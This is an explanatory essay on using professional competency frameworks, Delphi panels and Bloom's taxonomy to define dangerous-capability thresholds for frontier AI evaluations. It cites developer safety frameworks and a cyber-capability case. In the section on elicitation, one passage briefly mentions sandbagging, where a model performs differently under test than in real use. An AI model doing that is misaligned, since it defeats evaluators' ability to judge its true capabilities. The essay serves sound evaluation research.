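# Core competency documents and skill taxonomies as a way to define dangerous-capability thresholds for AI

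## What a competency document is and what it would do for an AI evaluation

A competency document is a professional body's written list of what its members must be able to do. Schools of nursing or pharmacy teach to such lists, and examiners test against them. The bodies that issue them usually search the literature, poll experts and then sort the agreed skills by level. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to add safeguards, or to halt development, once a model reaches a certain level of ability in an area where misuse or accident could do severe harm. Some of them define that level by comparison with a human worker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one such level at the point where a model helps each of the company's researchers as much as a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. Anthropic (2026) records a threshold from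 March 2025 for the full automation of "entry-level AI research work". Neither phrase breaks the job down into skills, so two teams of evaluators might test quite different things. The method that professions use could perhaps supply the missing list of skills.

### Competency, proficiency and standard

A competency is the ability to do a defined kind of work to a stated standard, and it combines knowledge, skill and judgement. A core competency document is a professional body's agreed list of the competencies a role requires. The International Pharmaceutical Federation's 2012 list, for example, includes advising on disease prevention and tailoring communication to the patient's needs. Much of the literature calls this kind of document a "competency framework".

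The terms "competency" and "competence" are used inconsistently, which matters for AI. Mills, Middleton and colleagues (2020), in *Proposing a re-conceptualisation of competency framework terminology for health*, ran text searches on 623 publications about competency frameworks, analysed 70 of them closely, and found two uses with separate origins. In the United States, the Harvard psychologist David McClelland proposed in 1973 that competency was a better indicator of job performance than IQ tests, and educators came to treat it as a set of personal attributes that keep developing. In Britain, employers in the 1980s wanted common standards for recruitment and work-based qualifications, and they used "competence" to mean doing a particular job to a required level, which a person either met or did not. Four of the seven health frameworks that Mills and colleagues examined mixed the two uses,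 and the World Health Organization, where several of the team worked, had used both definitions in its own documents.

Their remedy is a glossary that gives each idea its own word. Proficiency is how well someone performs, and it ranges from novice to expert. A standard is the level of proficiency that a role requires, or that makes someone safe to perform a task. Someone who performs to that standard is competent, and anyone below it is not. Their example is a therapist who prescribes exercise. Following a set protocol takes fairly little proficiency, while fitting a programme to one patient's circumstances takes more. A list that contains only "prescribes exercise" doesn't show which of these the profession requires.

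A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In the glossary's terms, it is a standard, which is a single point on a continuous scale. A list of skills does not set a threshold by itself, because someone still has to decide how well the model must perform them.

Mills and colleagues count attitudes as part of a competency, alongside knowledge and skills, and a medical framework may well include commitment to good care. A model's attitudes matter much less when the concern is what an attacker could get out of it, because the attacker will try to get around them. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds.

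Educators and employers have also long disagreed over whether a list of tasks can describe a profession. Educators call such lists reductionist because they miss the complexity of real practice. Employers reply that nobody can directly observe an attribute like resilience, so a framework full of attributes is a poor measuring tool. For AI, a task list looks like the better starting point, since testers can only observe what a model does. But the educators' objection still applies, because a model might manage every task on a list and fail to combine them.

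### What the document would add to a test for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such a test as a measurement on proxy tasks, chosen because they give strong evidence of where the model stands relative to a threshold. Testers need proxies because they can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions about the underlying science. The paper also acknowledges that thresholds can be "fairly abstract".

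Test designers now rely largely on their own judgement to turn an abstract capability threshold into concrete questions. A core competency document would put that judgement in writing, so outsiders could see which of the required skills an evaluation covers and which it leaves out.

A competency document would also guard against confusing the evaluation criterion with the metric, a mistake that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn about in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. The criterion is what makes an answer correct or good, and the metric is the formula that turns the criterion into a number. Evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric was suitable. This is an easy mistake to make when no description of the skill exists apart from the benchmark, because evaluators then treat the score as the definition of the skill.

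Developers already work from threat models, which describe who might cause harm, by what route, and what those people now lack. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need. This resembles how a profession works out what a role requires, but the thresholds Google publishes are one-sentence descriptions of an outcome and do not spell out the set of capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes a similar practice called a bottleneck assessment. Domain experts name the missing skills that hold attackers back, such as hands-on laboratory work, and testers check whether the model can make up for the lack.

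A pharmacist's competence does not depend on what the public can look up, but an AI evaluation often needs to measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that a model adds to existing tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for evaluators to ask how a model's performance changes a credible threat pathway, as well as whether it can complete a task. A model could have a competency in full and add very little, because a search engine already offers the same help. It could also be dangerous with only one competency on the list, if that is the one an attacker was missing. A competency document for AI evaluation would therefore need to include a threat model, which an ordinary professional list does not.

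### Two meanings of "passed"

A student who passes an exam has shown the skill it tests. But a report that an AI model "passed" its dangerous-capability evaluation could mean either that the model solved the tasks, which is bad news, or that the testers found no cause for concern.

OpenAI's evaluation of its model Astra shows the difference between passing an exam and judging competence from a body of evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra did well on those too, and OpenAI treated all the evidence together as grounds for stronger safeguards.

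A model *reaches the threshold* when it shows the dangerous skill at the level set in advance. A developer has *ruled out* the threshold when the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the model falls below it. For a time, neither may be true. Astra was in this position for about three and a half weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of its two levels. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did reach the level. Between those dates, OpenAI also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

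Anthropic described a similar but less certain position in February 2026. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research ability, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The burden of proof is also the reverse of that in a licensing exam. The exam protects the public from candidates who lack a skill, so a candidate gets no licence until there is evidence of it. A dangerous-capability evaluation protects the public from a model that has a skill no one has noticed, so doubt is a reason to treat the model as capable.

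A low score is also weaker evidence about a model than about a human candidate, who generally wants to do well. A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out its best performance, and better techniques keep appearing. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. The company also studies sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under test than it would in real use. So a model that failed even a well-made exam, with a passing mark that a profession would accept, could still have reached the threshold. Google partly addresses this by setting "alert thresholds", designed to warn the company if a model may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment.

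### From literature review to cut score

Writing a competency document and building an exam from it takes five main steps. Drafters first review the literature to collect the skills that earlier studies and standards attribute to the role. A panel of experts then rates those skills, often in a Delphi study, in which members rate anonymously over repeated rounds, with feedback between rounds, until they reach a preset level of agreement. The drafters sort the skills the panel keeps by level, often with Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning objectives into six levels by the thinking they require. For an exam, they next write a test blueprint, a table stating how much of the test goes to each competency and level. Many bodies base it partly on a job task analysis, a study of what practitioners do, how often and with what consequences. Finally, they set a cut score, the score that separates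 passing from failing. For the therapist, the drafters would find exercise prescription in the literature, the panel would keep it, and the drafters would decide whether a newcomer must only recall when exercise is unsafe or must design a programme for a complicated patient. The blueprint would then set the share of questions on exercise prescription. The aim throughout is validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, which here is that the person can practise safely.

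AI developers already have something like the last step. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores on automated tests that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold, though the final decision rests on a wider judgement of all the evidence. The Google DeepMind researchers prefer evaluations that track gradual improvement to "a binary pass-fail approach". That preference is compatible with a cut score, because evaluators can measure proficiency, in Mills and colleagues' sense, and then set the cut score.

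Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational objectives, which are statements of what a student should be able to do after instruction. People sometimes call it a "psychometric taxonomy", but this is imprecise, because psychometrics measures abilities and other mental attributes through tests, and Bloom's taxonomy has no unit and produces no score. An examiner who labels a question "analysis" records the kind of thinking the question is meant to require. The label doesn't measure how hard the question is or how able a person or model must be to answer it.

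Taxonomies of measured abilities are based on test scores. Psychologists built the best known, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, from the scores of many people. They found which kinds of task the same people tend to do well or badly on, and grouped those into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. Bloom's categories came from educators' judgements about what teaching aims at rather than from test scores.

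In a chapter published by the OECD, the AI researcher Hernández-Orallo prefers abilities to skills as the basis for evaluating AI. He argues that skills and knowledge must ultimately develop from abilities unless someone programs them in specifically, and he discusses a taxonomy of 14 abilities that could apply to both people and machines. He also argues that evaluators cannot simply use human tests to measure AI. His case is strong for describing a system in general, but a capability threshold concerns one particular kind of work, and a developer cannot tell from a profile of a model's memory and reasoning alone whether the model can do that work. A list of competencies is closer to what a developer needs for setting a threshold, as long as nobody reads its levels as measurements.

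It is still unclear whether the chain can pick the domains that a dangerous-capability evaluation should test, and whether it can set the threshold, the level of performance in those domains at which the developer must act. The answers could differ, because a panel might well agree on which skills an attack requires and still have little basis for saying how much help with them makes an attack likely. Professions can look at good and bad practitioners when they decide where safe practice begins, but there are few cases of harm on the scale that these thresholds concern.

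## How a profession drafts and agrees on its list of competencies

Drafters start by deciding whose work the list will describe and how experienced that person should be. In *Developing a list of core competencies for medical aspects of healthcare delivery*, McCarthy, Borley and colleagues (2023) wanted a list for doctors who treat older people in British care homes. Family doctors, geriatricians, psychiatrists and palliative care physicians all do some of this work, and a list written by doctors from one specialty would probably have favoured that specialty's view. So the team asked what any doctor who works regularly in a care home needs to know.

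A competency list that covers several professions can include items specific to one of them. *Consensus on Core Competencies of Undergraduate Life Sciences Students for Entry-Level Participation* (Cano, Cosano-Pérez et al., 2026) sets out what students in Spain should learn before they join a clinical-trial team. These teams take graduates in biology and pharmacy as well as medicine, yet the final list includes three competencies specific to physicians, in an area that covers prescribing trial drugs. According to the paper, such items should be read as things a student should be aware of, rather than able to do. A test designer would need to know that, because the wording of the list alone suggests a much harder test.

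### From the literature to a draft

The care-home team searched three medical databases and two specialist websites, screened 508 articles and kept 22. From these they extracted 456 competencies, many of them near-duplicates, then merged, deleted and reworded until 61 remained. Most of the articles were American, so the team reworded some of the statements to fit British practice. They also used Bloom's taxonomy to guide the phrasing, so that teachers could teach and assess each statement. Then they split the 61 into the smallest pieces they could, giving 124 items that a panellist could accept or reject one at a time.

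The 61 competencies and the 124 items cover the same content, so the length of a list is partly a drafting choice. A framework with 109 competencies isn't necessarily more demanding than one with 48. A report that an AI model had mastered 80% of a list would call for the same caution, since drafters could raise that figure by splitting one easy skill into five items.

Published articles may also miss what people do in a particular country or workplace. He, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a competency framework for public health nurses in China*, faced this problem because "public health nurse" is not an official job title in China. Besides reviewing 40 publications, they used the national standards for public health services to work out what a nurse would need to know to deliver each service, and they interviewed 22 doctors, nurses and managers. They then drafted a list of 52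 competencies from these sources.

Other drafters start from existing lists. *Education and training of clinical research professionals* describes a 2013 meeting at which drug companies, universities and trial sites noticed that clinical research had no globally recognised competency standard. They formed a task force, which collected the published lists for separate roles and merged them into one framework with eight domains.

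### The panel and its rounds

In a classic Delphi study, the first questionnaire asks open questions, and the researchers turn the answers into statements for the experts to rate in later rounds. Most competency projects use a modified version that starts from a draft, as all three projects above did. *Delphi Technique on Nursing Competence Studies* (Furtado, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 such studies and found panels of 7 to 181 experts. Most of the panels reached consensus by the second round. Anonymity is meant to stop a dominant member from swaying the rest, but it is rarely complete, because the researchers know who the panellists are and the panellists may know each other.

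McCarthy and colleagues approached 34 people and had 23 on the panel by the end. Panellists could vote to include an item, exclude it or send it back for further development, and including or excluding an item took 80% of the vote. The pandemic interrupted the work for almost three years after the first round, so the team asked the panel to vote again on the items already agreed. After three rounds, 109 items remained. The panel agreed most easily on general skills such as managing frailty, and less easily on specialist knowledge of particular diseases and on how far a doctor should help to run the home.

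Any item still short of 80% agreement after the third round was dropped, even if most of the panel wanted it. That rule makes sense for a curriculum, where teaching time is limited. It would be riskier for a list of dangerous skills, because the minority who consider a skill essential to an attack might be right. A panel could instead keep disputed items and label them.

The Spanish project used a RAND-modified Delphi process, with two rounds of questionnaires and an online meeting between them. A working group of five drafted 48 competencies, and a panel of 18 rated each from 1 to 9 for importance. To be kept, a competency needed a mean rating of at least 7, with at least 70% of its ratings between 7 and 9. The second condition can exclude a competency that divides the panel but still has a high enough mean. If six of ten experts rated a competency 9 and the other four rated it 4, the mean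 would be exactly 7, but only 60% of the ratings would be between 7 and 9.

Sixteen of the 18 panellists answered the first questionnaire, and 41 of the 48 items met the rule. One item, on developing a trial protocol, was dropped as too specialised. The other six went to the meeting, where the panel agreed on three and reworded three. The panel later accepted a newly proposed competency, which returned the total to 48. Cano and colleagues report "100% consensus" because all 18 members approved the finished document in the last step, not because every expert rated every item as important. In the second round, two of the 17 who replied did not agree with all the decisions made at the meeting.

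In the Chinese study, the numerical rule eliminated no competencies. He and colleagues required a mean of at least 4 out of 5 and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of no more than 0.25, and all 52 items met both conditions in the first round. Based on the 21 experts' written comments, the team removed six competencies, added four and merged two pairs. After the second round, they removed two more that overlapped with others, leaving 46.

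| Study | Final panel | Rounds | Rule for keeping an item | Items before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues | 23 | 3 | At least 80% vote to include | 124, then 109 |
| Cano and colleagues | 18 | 2, plus a meeting | Mean of at least 7 out of 9, and at least 70% of ratings from 7 to 9 | 48, then 48 (one dropped, one added) |
| He and colleagues | 21 | 2 | Mean of at least 4 out of 5, and coefficient of variation of at most 0.25 | 52, then 46 |

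He and colleagues also measured how closely their experts agreed on the ranking of the items, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.156 in the first round and 0.171 in the second. The experts rated every item as important but agreed very little on which mattered most. The researchers suggest that the ratings were so high throughout that the scale could hardly distinguish between items.

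The team nevertheless converted the ratings into weights. Health education and promotion, with a mean of 4.95, got a weight of 0.280, and health management, with a mean of 4.90, got 0.196. On a panel of 21, the gap in means amounts to one expert giving one more point, but an examiner who followed the weights would devote over 40% more of the exam to health education than to health management.

After the rounds, drafters often take the list to a wider group before publishing it. Representatives of the bodies that certify practitioners tend to join at this stage. Work on the list can continue after publication, and both the Spanish and the Chinese teams say their lists need further validation.

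### Putting a number on agreement

Many studies summarise the votes on each item with one of two indices. One is the item content validity index, the share of experts who rate the item relevant. Experts usually rate each item on a four-point scale from "not relevant" to "highly relevant", and a 3 or 4 counts as relevant. A common minimum for panels of six or more experts is 0.78. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale* used this minimum to test a questionnaire for medical sciences students. Among the nursing studies that Furtado and colleagues reviewed, the minimum ranged from 0.75 to 0.90.

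The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the other index, the content validity ratio, in 1975. It asks experts to choose between "essential", "useful, but not essential" and "not necessary", and counts only the first answer:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is −1 if nobody does, 0 if half do and +1 if everyone does.

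Suppose 12 of 14 experts rate an item relevant, and 12 of the 14 also call it essential. The content validity index is 12/14, or 0.86, and the content validity ratio is (12 − 7)/7, or 0.71. The ratio is lower only because its scale starts at −1. Doubling a share of votes and subtracting 1 converts it into the ratio. A reader comparing 0.86 from one study with 0.71 from another could easily see a difference in agreement where there is none.

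The choice of question matters more than the choice of scale. *Mapping the core competencies and entrustable professional activities of medical ethics* (Mashayekhi and Khabaz Mafinejad, 2023) had 16 experts judge six competencies for medical teachers, using one index for relevance and Lawshe's ratio for whether each was essential. All the experts thought managing organisational ethics in healthcare was relevant (a score of 1), but only half thought it essential (a score of 0 on Lawshe's ratio), and it was dropped from the list. Experts on weapons or hacking could no doubt name many relevant skills, but a threshold depends on the essential ones, so Lawshe's question seems the better one to ask them.

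The minimum ratio depends on the size of the panel. *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) calculates it by assuming that each expert votes by tossing a coin. In 14 tosses, 11 or more heads come up 2.9% of the time (470 of 16,384 possible outcomes), and 10 or more come up 9% of the time. With the usual 5% limit, a panel of 14 therefore needs 11 "essential" votes, so the item with 12 stays on the list. Panels of five, six or seven must be unanimous, whereas a panel of 40 needs only 26 votes, or 65%, so an item can stay on the list even if 14 experts do not consider it essential.

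The content validity index makes no such allowance for chance. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity* (2007) corrects for this by subtracting the probability of getting exactly that many votes by chance and rescaling the result. The correction barely changes the index for 12 votes out of 14, from 0.857 to 0.856, but cuts it from 0.67 to 0.47 for two votes out of three. The main worry with a panel of experts is that they trained in the same places and share the same blind spots. This is a more likely reason for them to agree than random voting, and no formula applied to their votes can detect it.

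Some studies also report one figure for the whole list, which needs careful reading. *The content validity index* (2006) found that researchers calculate it in two ways, often without stating which. One method takes the share of items that every expert rated relevant, and the other averages the item scores. If 14 experts all rate five of ten items relevant and split 12 to 2 in favor of the other five, the first method gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.93.

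### Job task analysis

A Delphi panel gives its opinion of what practitioners should be able to do. A licensing board may have to defend its exam to people who fail it, so it also collects evidence on what practitioners actually do. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards, which develops the licensing exam for psychologists in the United States and Canada, runs a job task analysis every seven to ten years, according to its paper *How an Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP) Item is Developed*. Expert panels identify the knowledge and skills a newly independent psychologist needs, thousands of licensed psychologists check the panels' work in a survey, and the results determine the test blueprint.

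Boards typically combine the frequency and consequences of each task into a weight, and their choice of formula can change the exam considerably. If physiotherapists rate both on a scale of 1 to 5, setting home exercises might score 5 for frequency and 2 for consequence, while recognising a spinal emergency might score 1 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives home exercises a weight of 10 and the emergency a weight of 5, whereas adding them gives 7 and 6. Multiplication gives relatively less weight to rare tasks with grave consequences, which would be a flaw in an evaluation concerned with catastrophe.

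Job task analysis would suit some capability thresholds better than others. A company that sets a threshold at the level of its own research engineers could survey them about their work. People whom security firms employ to break into computer systems legally could answer a similar survey. Nobody can survey a population of experienced biological attackers, so a list of competencies for that threat would have to rely much more on expert opinion.

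### How far to trust the finished list

Agreement among experts is reasonable evidence that a list covers the work, because people who do a job know most of its parts. It is much weaker evidence that the listed skills cause good performance. To show that, researchers would have to compare patient outcomes between practitioners who have a skill and those who lack it. Furtado and colleagues warn that reaching consensus doesn't mean that a panel has found the correct answer, and Cano and colleagues describe agreement as "shared perspectives rather than objective truth". Cano and colleagues also note that there is no validated way yet to assess the competencies on their list, so for now such a comparison would be hard to run.

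Health professions rarely report evaluating their competency frameworks. *CONFERD-HP* (Batt, Tavares and colleagues, 2022) drew on an earlier review of 190 such frameworks. About a third planned or recommended an evaluation, but only seven (4%) reported carrying one out.

The list also depends on who helps write it. *Stakeholder Engagement in Competency Framework Development in Health Professions* (Lepre, Palermo and colleagues, 2021) examined 73 papers on how frameworks were developed. Practitioners of the profession took part in 86% of them, academics in 75%, employers in 37%, patients and other service users in 19%, and members of other professions in 12%. None of the papers explained why it had involved the number of groups it did.

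Participation figures may overstate how broad the consultation was. Close to 10,000 people contributed to a revision of the standards for Australia's registered nurses, but only seven of them were patients or consumers. A cancer genetics project counted nine "consumers" on its panel, but all nine were graduates of an advanced degree in cancer nursing.

The care-home list shows how a panel's background can affect the content. Geriatricians were the largest group, with six of the 23 seats, and McCarthy and colleagues think the list probably over-represents their view. The equivalent Dutch and American lists include leadership of the organisation among doctors' competencies. The British list does not, which McCarthy and colleagues suggest may reflect how Britain divides and funds its care. They also note that the list covers recognising and treating delirium but has little on preventing it,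 although the evidence for prevention is growing. In their view, a Delphi study is better at reaching consensus than at producing new ideas. A panel asked about dangerous uses of AI would probably have the same weakness, and its list would omit any attack route that nobody had thought of.

Researchers can also influence the outcome. In the Spanish study, one senior expert at each of six institutions was to invite two colleagues. All the panellists received background material from a university course that two of the authors coordinate. This helped them use terms consistently, but it may also have nudged them towards the authors' view of the subject. One of the nursing studies in the review by Furtado and colleagues chose its final panel from experts whose first-round answers were not "atypical", which produces agreement by removing people who disagree.

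Researchers can adjust the consensus rule during a study. Only three of those 20 nursing studies stated explicitly that they had fixed the rule before they began, and one team changed its rule partway through. Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the ratings can thereby control how long the list is. According to *Developing public health competency statements and frameworks*, nobody has validated a threshold for agreement.

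Readers can allow for these problems only if drafters disclose what they did, and many do not. Of the 190 frameworks, 42% included a full rationale for their choice of methods, and 11% reported involving patients. In response, Batt and colleagues used their own Delphi study to develop CONFERD-HP, a checklist of what a report on a new competency framework should contain. They invited 155 people, including framework authors, journal editors and regulators, and 35 joined the panel. Thirty of them rated the draft items in the second round and 17 in the third, with consensus set at 70% agreement. Nine attended workshops on the wording.

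The finished checklist has 20 items. Drafters must define "competency", explain how they gathered and used the literature, and describe every step of the process, including any changes to the standard method. They must also state who contributed and how they chose those people, how they evaluated the draft, who paid for the work and how they handled conflicts of interest. *Development and validation of a national clinical pharmacy competency framework*, which covers hospital pharmacists in Austria, used the checklist.

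A panel that listed the skills behind a capability threshold could adopt most of the CONFERD-HP checklist as it stands, though it might have to withhold some details of the skills. The checklist does not require evidence that people who meet the list of competencies perform better than people who don't. Chen, Rhoney and colleagues (2026) later published a separate standard, *CORE-HPE Reporting Guidelines*, for reporting research on the outcomes of competency-based education.

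## How competencies are sorted by Bloom's taxonomy

Drafters often give each competency a level from Bloom's taxonomy to specify how well someone must perform it. Without a level, a panel can agree that a doctor must "manage delirium" but disagree on whether that means recognising the condition from a textbook description or working out its cause in a patient who takes ten medicines. The levels make a list more precise, but the evidence that people have to master them in order is weak, and people who sort the same item often choose different levels.

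### The levels in 1956 and 2001

In 1956 a committee of college examiners led by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom published *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*. The committee divided objectives into three domains: cognitive (thinking), affective (attitudes and values) and psychomotor (physical skill). The 1956 volume covers the cognitive domain, and "Bloom's taxonomy" usually refers to that domain's six levels. In 2001 a team led by Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl published a revision that changed the level names to verbs and swapped the top two levels.

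| 1956 | 2001 | What the learner does | Typical verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | 1. Remember | Retrieves facts or methods from memory | list, recall |
| 2. Comprehension | 2. Understand | Works out what information means | paraphrase, summarise |
| 3. Application | 3. Apply | Uses a procedure in a given situation | solve, operate |
| 4. Analysis | 4. Analyse | Breaks material into parts and finds how they relate | differentiate, subdivide |
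| 5. Synthesis | 6. Create | Puts parts together into a new whole | design, assemble |
| 6. Evaluation | 5. Evaluate | Judges something against criteria | judge, justify |

The revision also added a second dimension. Allen and Kay explain in *Bloom's Extended Taxonomy Revised* that the 1956 scheme combined the kind of information involved with what a person does with it, such as recalling it. The 2001 team separated the two by defining four kinds of knowledge. Factual knowledge covers terms and details, and conceptual knowledge covers categories, principles and theories. Procedural knowledge is knowing how and when to do something, and metacognitive knowledge is knowledge about thinking, including one's own. Pairing the six levels with the four kinds of knowledge gives 24 cells into which an objective can fall. For example, naming the steps for setting up a microscope involves remembering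 procedural knowledge, while setting one up involves applying it.

Each level is also divided into narrower processes, with 19 across all levels. "Apply" has two processes, executing, which means carrying out a procedure on a familiar task, and implementing, which means using one on an unfamiliar task. The difference is similar to that between a therapist who follows a set exercise protocol and one who fits a programme to an unusual patient. A capability threshold that only required a model to "apply" laboratory methods would not specify whether the tasks had to be familiar or unfamiliar.

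### Placing a skill by its verb

A drafter can write the same skill at several levels by changing the verb and the task. For exercise prescription, three of the levels might look like this:

- **Remember:** list the conditions that make exercise unsafe.
- **Apply:** use the standard protocol to prescribe exercises after a routine knee replacement.
- **Create:** design a programme for a patient who has a new knee and heart failure.

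An examiner could check the first with a multiple-choice question, but the third would require the candidate to produce a programme and an expert to judge it.

A competency's verb does not reliably indicate its Bloom level, partly because the published verb lists overlap. In the list printed in *The development and application of bioinformatics core competencies to improve bioinformatics training* (Mulder, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018), "explain" appears under three of the six levels and "select" under four.

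Larsen, Endo and Yee (2022), in *Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy*, tested whether the verbs in real exam questions indicate the questions' level. They sorted 940 biology questions, most of them from 12 courses at one American university, by level and kind of knowledge. In the 771 questions with a clear prompt word, they measured how evenly each common word was spread across the levels. On their index, a value near 0 means a word appears mostly at one level, and 1 means it is spread evenly over the levels where it occurs. The five most common action verbs ("describe", "explain", "name", "draw" and "identify") scored between 0.58 and 1.00. More than half of the questions had no action verb and used a word like "which" or "what" instead.

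The level also depends on what the candidate has already seen. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a question in which students interpret a graph. If the teacher has handed out a study guide with the accepted interpretations, the question requires only memory. Similarly, the "create" task above would become a memory task for a student whose lecturer had covered that patient, or for an AI model whose training data included the case.

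Drafters and reviewers still rely on verbs to assign competencies to Bloom's levels. *Geriatric core competencies for non-geriatricians and nurses* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 257 competencies from ten published lists, mainly by verb. It places 152 under "apply", 66 under "understand", 27 under "analyse" and only ten under "evaluate" or "create". The small number at the top levels may largely reflect the verbs that drafters like to use, so it is weak evidence that caring for old people takes little judgement.

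On the knowledge dimension, Yang and colleagues classed only 15 of the 257 competencies as procedural and two as metacognitive, so at least 135 of the "apply" items must involve factual or conceptual knowledge. Allen and Kay leave the cells for applying those two kinds of knowledge empty in their own grid, because they hold that a person applies a procedure and can't apply a bare fact. In the biology questions, most of the "apply" items involved procedural knowledge. The two teams evidently understood the same grid differently, so a level or a kind of knowledge may change its meaning when it is copied from one list into another.

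### The bioinformatics competencies

Bioinformatics is the use of computing to study biological data. The people who need some of it range from hospital doctors to software engineers, and the International Society for Computational Biology set up a task force to write one list of competencies for all of them. According to Mulder and colleagues, the task force first surveyed employers and training programmes, then revised its draft over several years, mostly at conference workshops.

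The workshops first divided people into users, scientists and engineers. Participants spent much of their time trying to define a "user" or to tell a scientist from an engineer, so the task force replaced these categories with ten roles, including physician, laboratory technician, ethicist and software developer. Participants also found that some of the 20 original competencies overlapped, such as applying knowledge of computing suited to the field, and analysing a problem and defining the computing it required. Removing such overlaps left 16.

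The task force tried three ways of recording how much of each competency a role required. Early workshops used yes-or-no answers, which gave course designers no information about depth. Later workshops used grades from 1 (no competency required) to 4 (specialist knowledge required), but these were too ambiguous for a useful discussion. The task force then adopted Bloom's levels, which come with definitions. It had to reword several competencies because verbs such as "apply" and "analyse" already imply a level. Many of the 16 competencies are now plain topics, such as "General biology", and the Bloom's level indicates what someone in the role must be able to do with that topic.

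The finished tables give a level for each competency in each role. A few of the entries are below. (A biocurator organises and annotates the records in biological databases.)

| Competency | Physician | Laboratory technician | Biocurator | Software developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in one area of biology | application | application to evaluation | application to evaluation | comprehension |
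| Technologies that generate biological data | knowledge | knowledge to evaluation | knowledge | comprehension |
| Command-line and scripting skills | N/A | knowledge | comprehension | analysis to evaluation |
| Teamwork | knowledge | analysis | analysis | application to analysis |

Some of these entries are informative. A software developer needs far more scripting than a physician and less biology, so a teacher could plan a different course for each. But "knowledge to evaluation" covers the whole scale, so a teacher can't use it to decide what a laboratory technician needs to learn. Of the 64 entries for physicians, technicians, ethicists and biocurators, 18 are ranges. Some of the ranges may be accurate, since one technician might only run a sequencing machine while another chooses which machine to buy. In that case, the role is too broad for a single level, and the drafters would do better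 to split it.

The paper calls its scale "Bloom's Revised Taxonomy" but uses the 1956 terms, apart from one use each of "understand" and "remember". The mistake makes little difference at the lower levels, but it could mislead an examiner at level 6, which is "evaluation" in the 1956 version and "create" in the revision.

*The ISCB competency framework v. 3* (Brooksbank, Brazas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ranges with a single minimum level for each role in each of its 13 competencies. The technologies that generate data became part of a broader competency, preparing data for computational analysis, which a laboratory technician now needs at the level of "knowledge", the bottom of the old range. Typically, at least five people in related jobs checked the levels for each role.

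The new version also breaks each competency down into specific knowledge, skills and attitudes. A person must show all of them at the required level to fulfil the competency. A single minimum is much more useful than a range for setting a capability threshold, because the developer has to know when to act. Requiring a model to show everything would be less safe, because a model that lacked one listed skill would fall below the threshold even if its user could easily supply that skill.

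The society's competencies have been more useful for checking courses than for testing people. The European Bioinformatics Institute and the University of Cambridge compared 71 of their short courses with the list of 16. The courses covered every competency, but the comparison also showed that the list didn't cover data curation well enough. A group convened by Health Education England adapted the list for hospital staff who would use patients' genomes. Its version specifies how much expertise each profession needs, but Mulder and colleagues point out that it gives no guidance on what evidence would show that someone had reached that level.

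### Using the levels for career stages

A minimum for each role doesn't show how a junior employee differs from a senior one. In *Competencies for bioinformatics core facility scientists* (Lloret-Llinares, Carvajal-López and colleagues, 2025), a working group added six competencies for staff who provide bioinformatics services to other researchers, such as managing projects and supporting users. It then surveyed 53 people about the level that three grades of scientist and their manager would each need. To make the survey easier, the group merged Bloom's six levels into three pairs: knowledge with comprehension, application with analysis, and synthesis with evaluation.

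*Team science competencies for clinical research professionals* (Mendell, Fritter and colleagues, 2024) uses Bloom's verbs directly to describe career levels for the nurses, coordinators, data managers and others who run clinical trials. The paper breaks 13 published competencies for working in scientific teams into 59 skills. It gives one example of each skill at each of three levels, 177 in all, using a consistent set of Bloom's verbs for each level.

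The three levels came from the task force that wrote the eight-domain framework for clinical research. People at the "fundamental" level perform essential tasks and may need supervision. "Skilled" staff work independently and accurately, and "advanced" staff can solve problems and supervise others.

These definitions mostly describe how independently someone works, which Bloom's levels do not cover. A new coordinator may have to judge whether a patient has understood a consent form, and a senior one still has to remember the rules on reporting side effects. A list that uses only verbs like "identify" for junior staff and only verbs like "evaluate" for senior staff will misdescribe both jobs. The group supports its levels only with its members' agreement and favourable comments at conferences, so it's hard to know how well the examples match what staff at each stage can do.

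### Whether the levels form a hierarchy

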